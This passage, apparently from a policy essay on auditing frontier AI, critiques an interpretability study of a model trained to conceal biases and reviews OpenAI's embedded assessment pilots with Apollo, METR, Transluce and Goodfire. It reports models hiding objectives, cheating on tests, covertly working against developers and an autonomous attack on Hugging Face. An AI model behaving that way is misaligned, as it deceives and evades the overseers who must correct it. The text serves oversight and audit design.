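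As a further control, the researcher repeated the analysis on about 57,000 pairs that had taught the model to follow the biases, not to conceal them. The features showed no significant difference there, which is evidence against the idea that they respond to any answer the training favoured.

The effect also disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation. This may mean the features are active only in the answer, but the published code cuts off each text after 512 tokens. If the researcher used the same limit here, some long conversations would have lost the answer altogether.

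The published details reveal two other problems. One of the five features listed as passing has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the threshold. The tests are also described as comparing the answers pair by pair, but the code treats the two sets as unrelated. Answers to the same conversation tend to have something in common, so this second mistake probably made the test too strict, and correcting it might add features.

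A corrected rerun would still have other limits. The analysis covers one layer of one model, and the researcher did not steer or remove any feature to see whether concealment changed. The answers also came from the model's own adversarial training, so the features might reflect familiarity with those texts. Testing on new conversations would help address this. Even then, an auditor would need examples of confessions to find the features, and most auditors lack such examples.

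### What outsiders need

The researcher's computation took 30 to 40 minutes on one rented processor, because everything it needed was public. Ai2, a research institute that also releases its training data and tools, reports a more ambitious case in which Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes.

To rerun an analysis, outsiders need at least the complete transcripts, the judge's instructions, the code and a log of failed tests. To run their own tests, they need the exact version of the model that the first auditors used. White-box methods require either the weights or a secure system for reading and changing activations, as well as the layers, thresholds and prompts that the first auditors chose. Retraining the model requires the data from every stage and the order of the stages. Developers of the leading closed models are unlikely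 to release all of this.

Outsiders also need to be able to publish what they find. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it had access to the final model, a version called "railfree" and the model's private reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR still reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models and decided which private information METR could disclose.

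Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw. But if the developer fixes a behaviour by retraining the model, it should keep the old version, or nobody can repeat the finding.

### Embedded assessments at OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only a finished model get involved too late. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

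In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

| Organisation | What it will examine | What it will work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
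| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests and many earlier transcripts |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Its own interpretability tools |

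Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for publication. Apollo will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

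Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project that lasts six weeks from early December. A fuller assessment is planned for early 2027. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. OpenAI may also request redactions. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

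METR's project may be the most relevant to an objective like chasing high scores, because METR will be able to examine versions of the model and the transcripts from its reinforcement learning. METR will also choose its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

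None of the projects is a blinded replication. Transluce comes closest to repeating part of an audit, because it can study OpenAI's tests and old transcripts and use some of its own tools. It would learn more about whether OpenAI's tests miss things if it recorded its own results before reading OpenAI's.

The pilots had produced no published results by early December. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits on Apollo's access could keep it from reaching a definitive finding.

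### Independence and access

OpenAI decides what all four organisations are allowed to see. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and for any further access, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who knows about a failed test might therefore decide not to mention it.

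Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Money is another source of dependence. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Goodfire has backing from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and that OpenAI considered buying it. Mowshowitz cites a report that Goodfire declined. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, including on its methods for preventing covert misbehaviour, so it knows the subject well but may find it harder to criticise those methods.

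An assessor who refused all conditions on access would be more independent but would have no internal records. Even a fully independent team could miss an objective that adversarial training had taught the model to hide if it had only a chat window. The conditions still make a favourable report less reassuring, because they make the assessor less likely to find a hidden objective if there is one.

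A warning published despite such restrictions deserves to be taken seriously, because the company had a chance to dispute it and the assessor had reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

Readers of a favourable report need to know what the assessors couldn't examine. Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits on its work. These terms seem more valuable than a general promise of editorial control, because they help readers tell whether the assessors searched thoroughly and found nothing or didn't search at all.

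Longer assessments would also help, since a developer's models and practices can change soon after a six-week visit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disputes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims, and warns that the work may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions.
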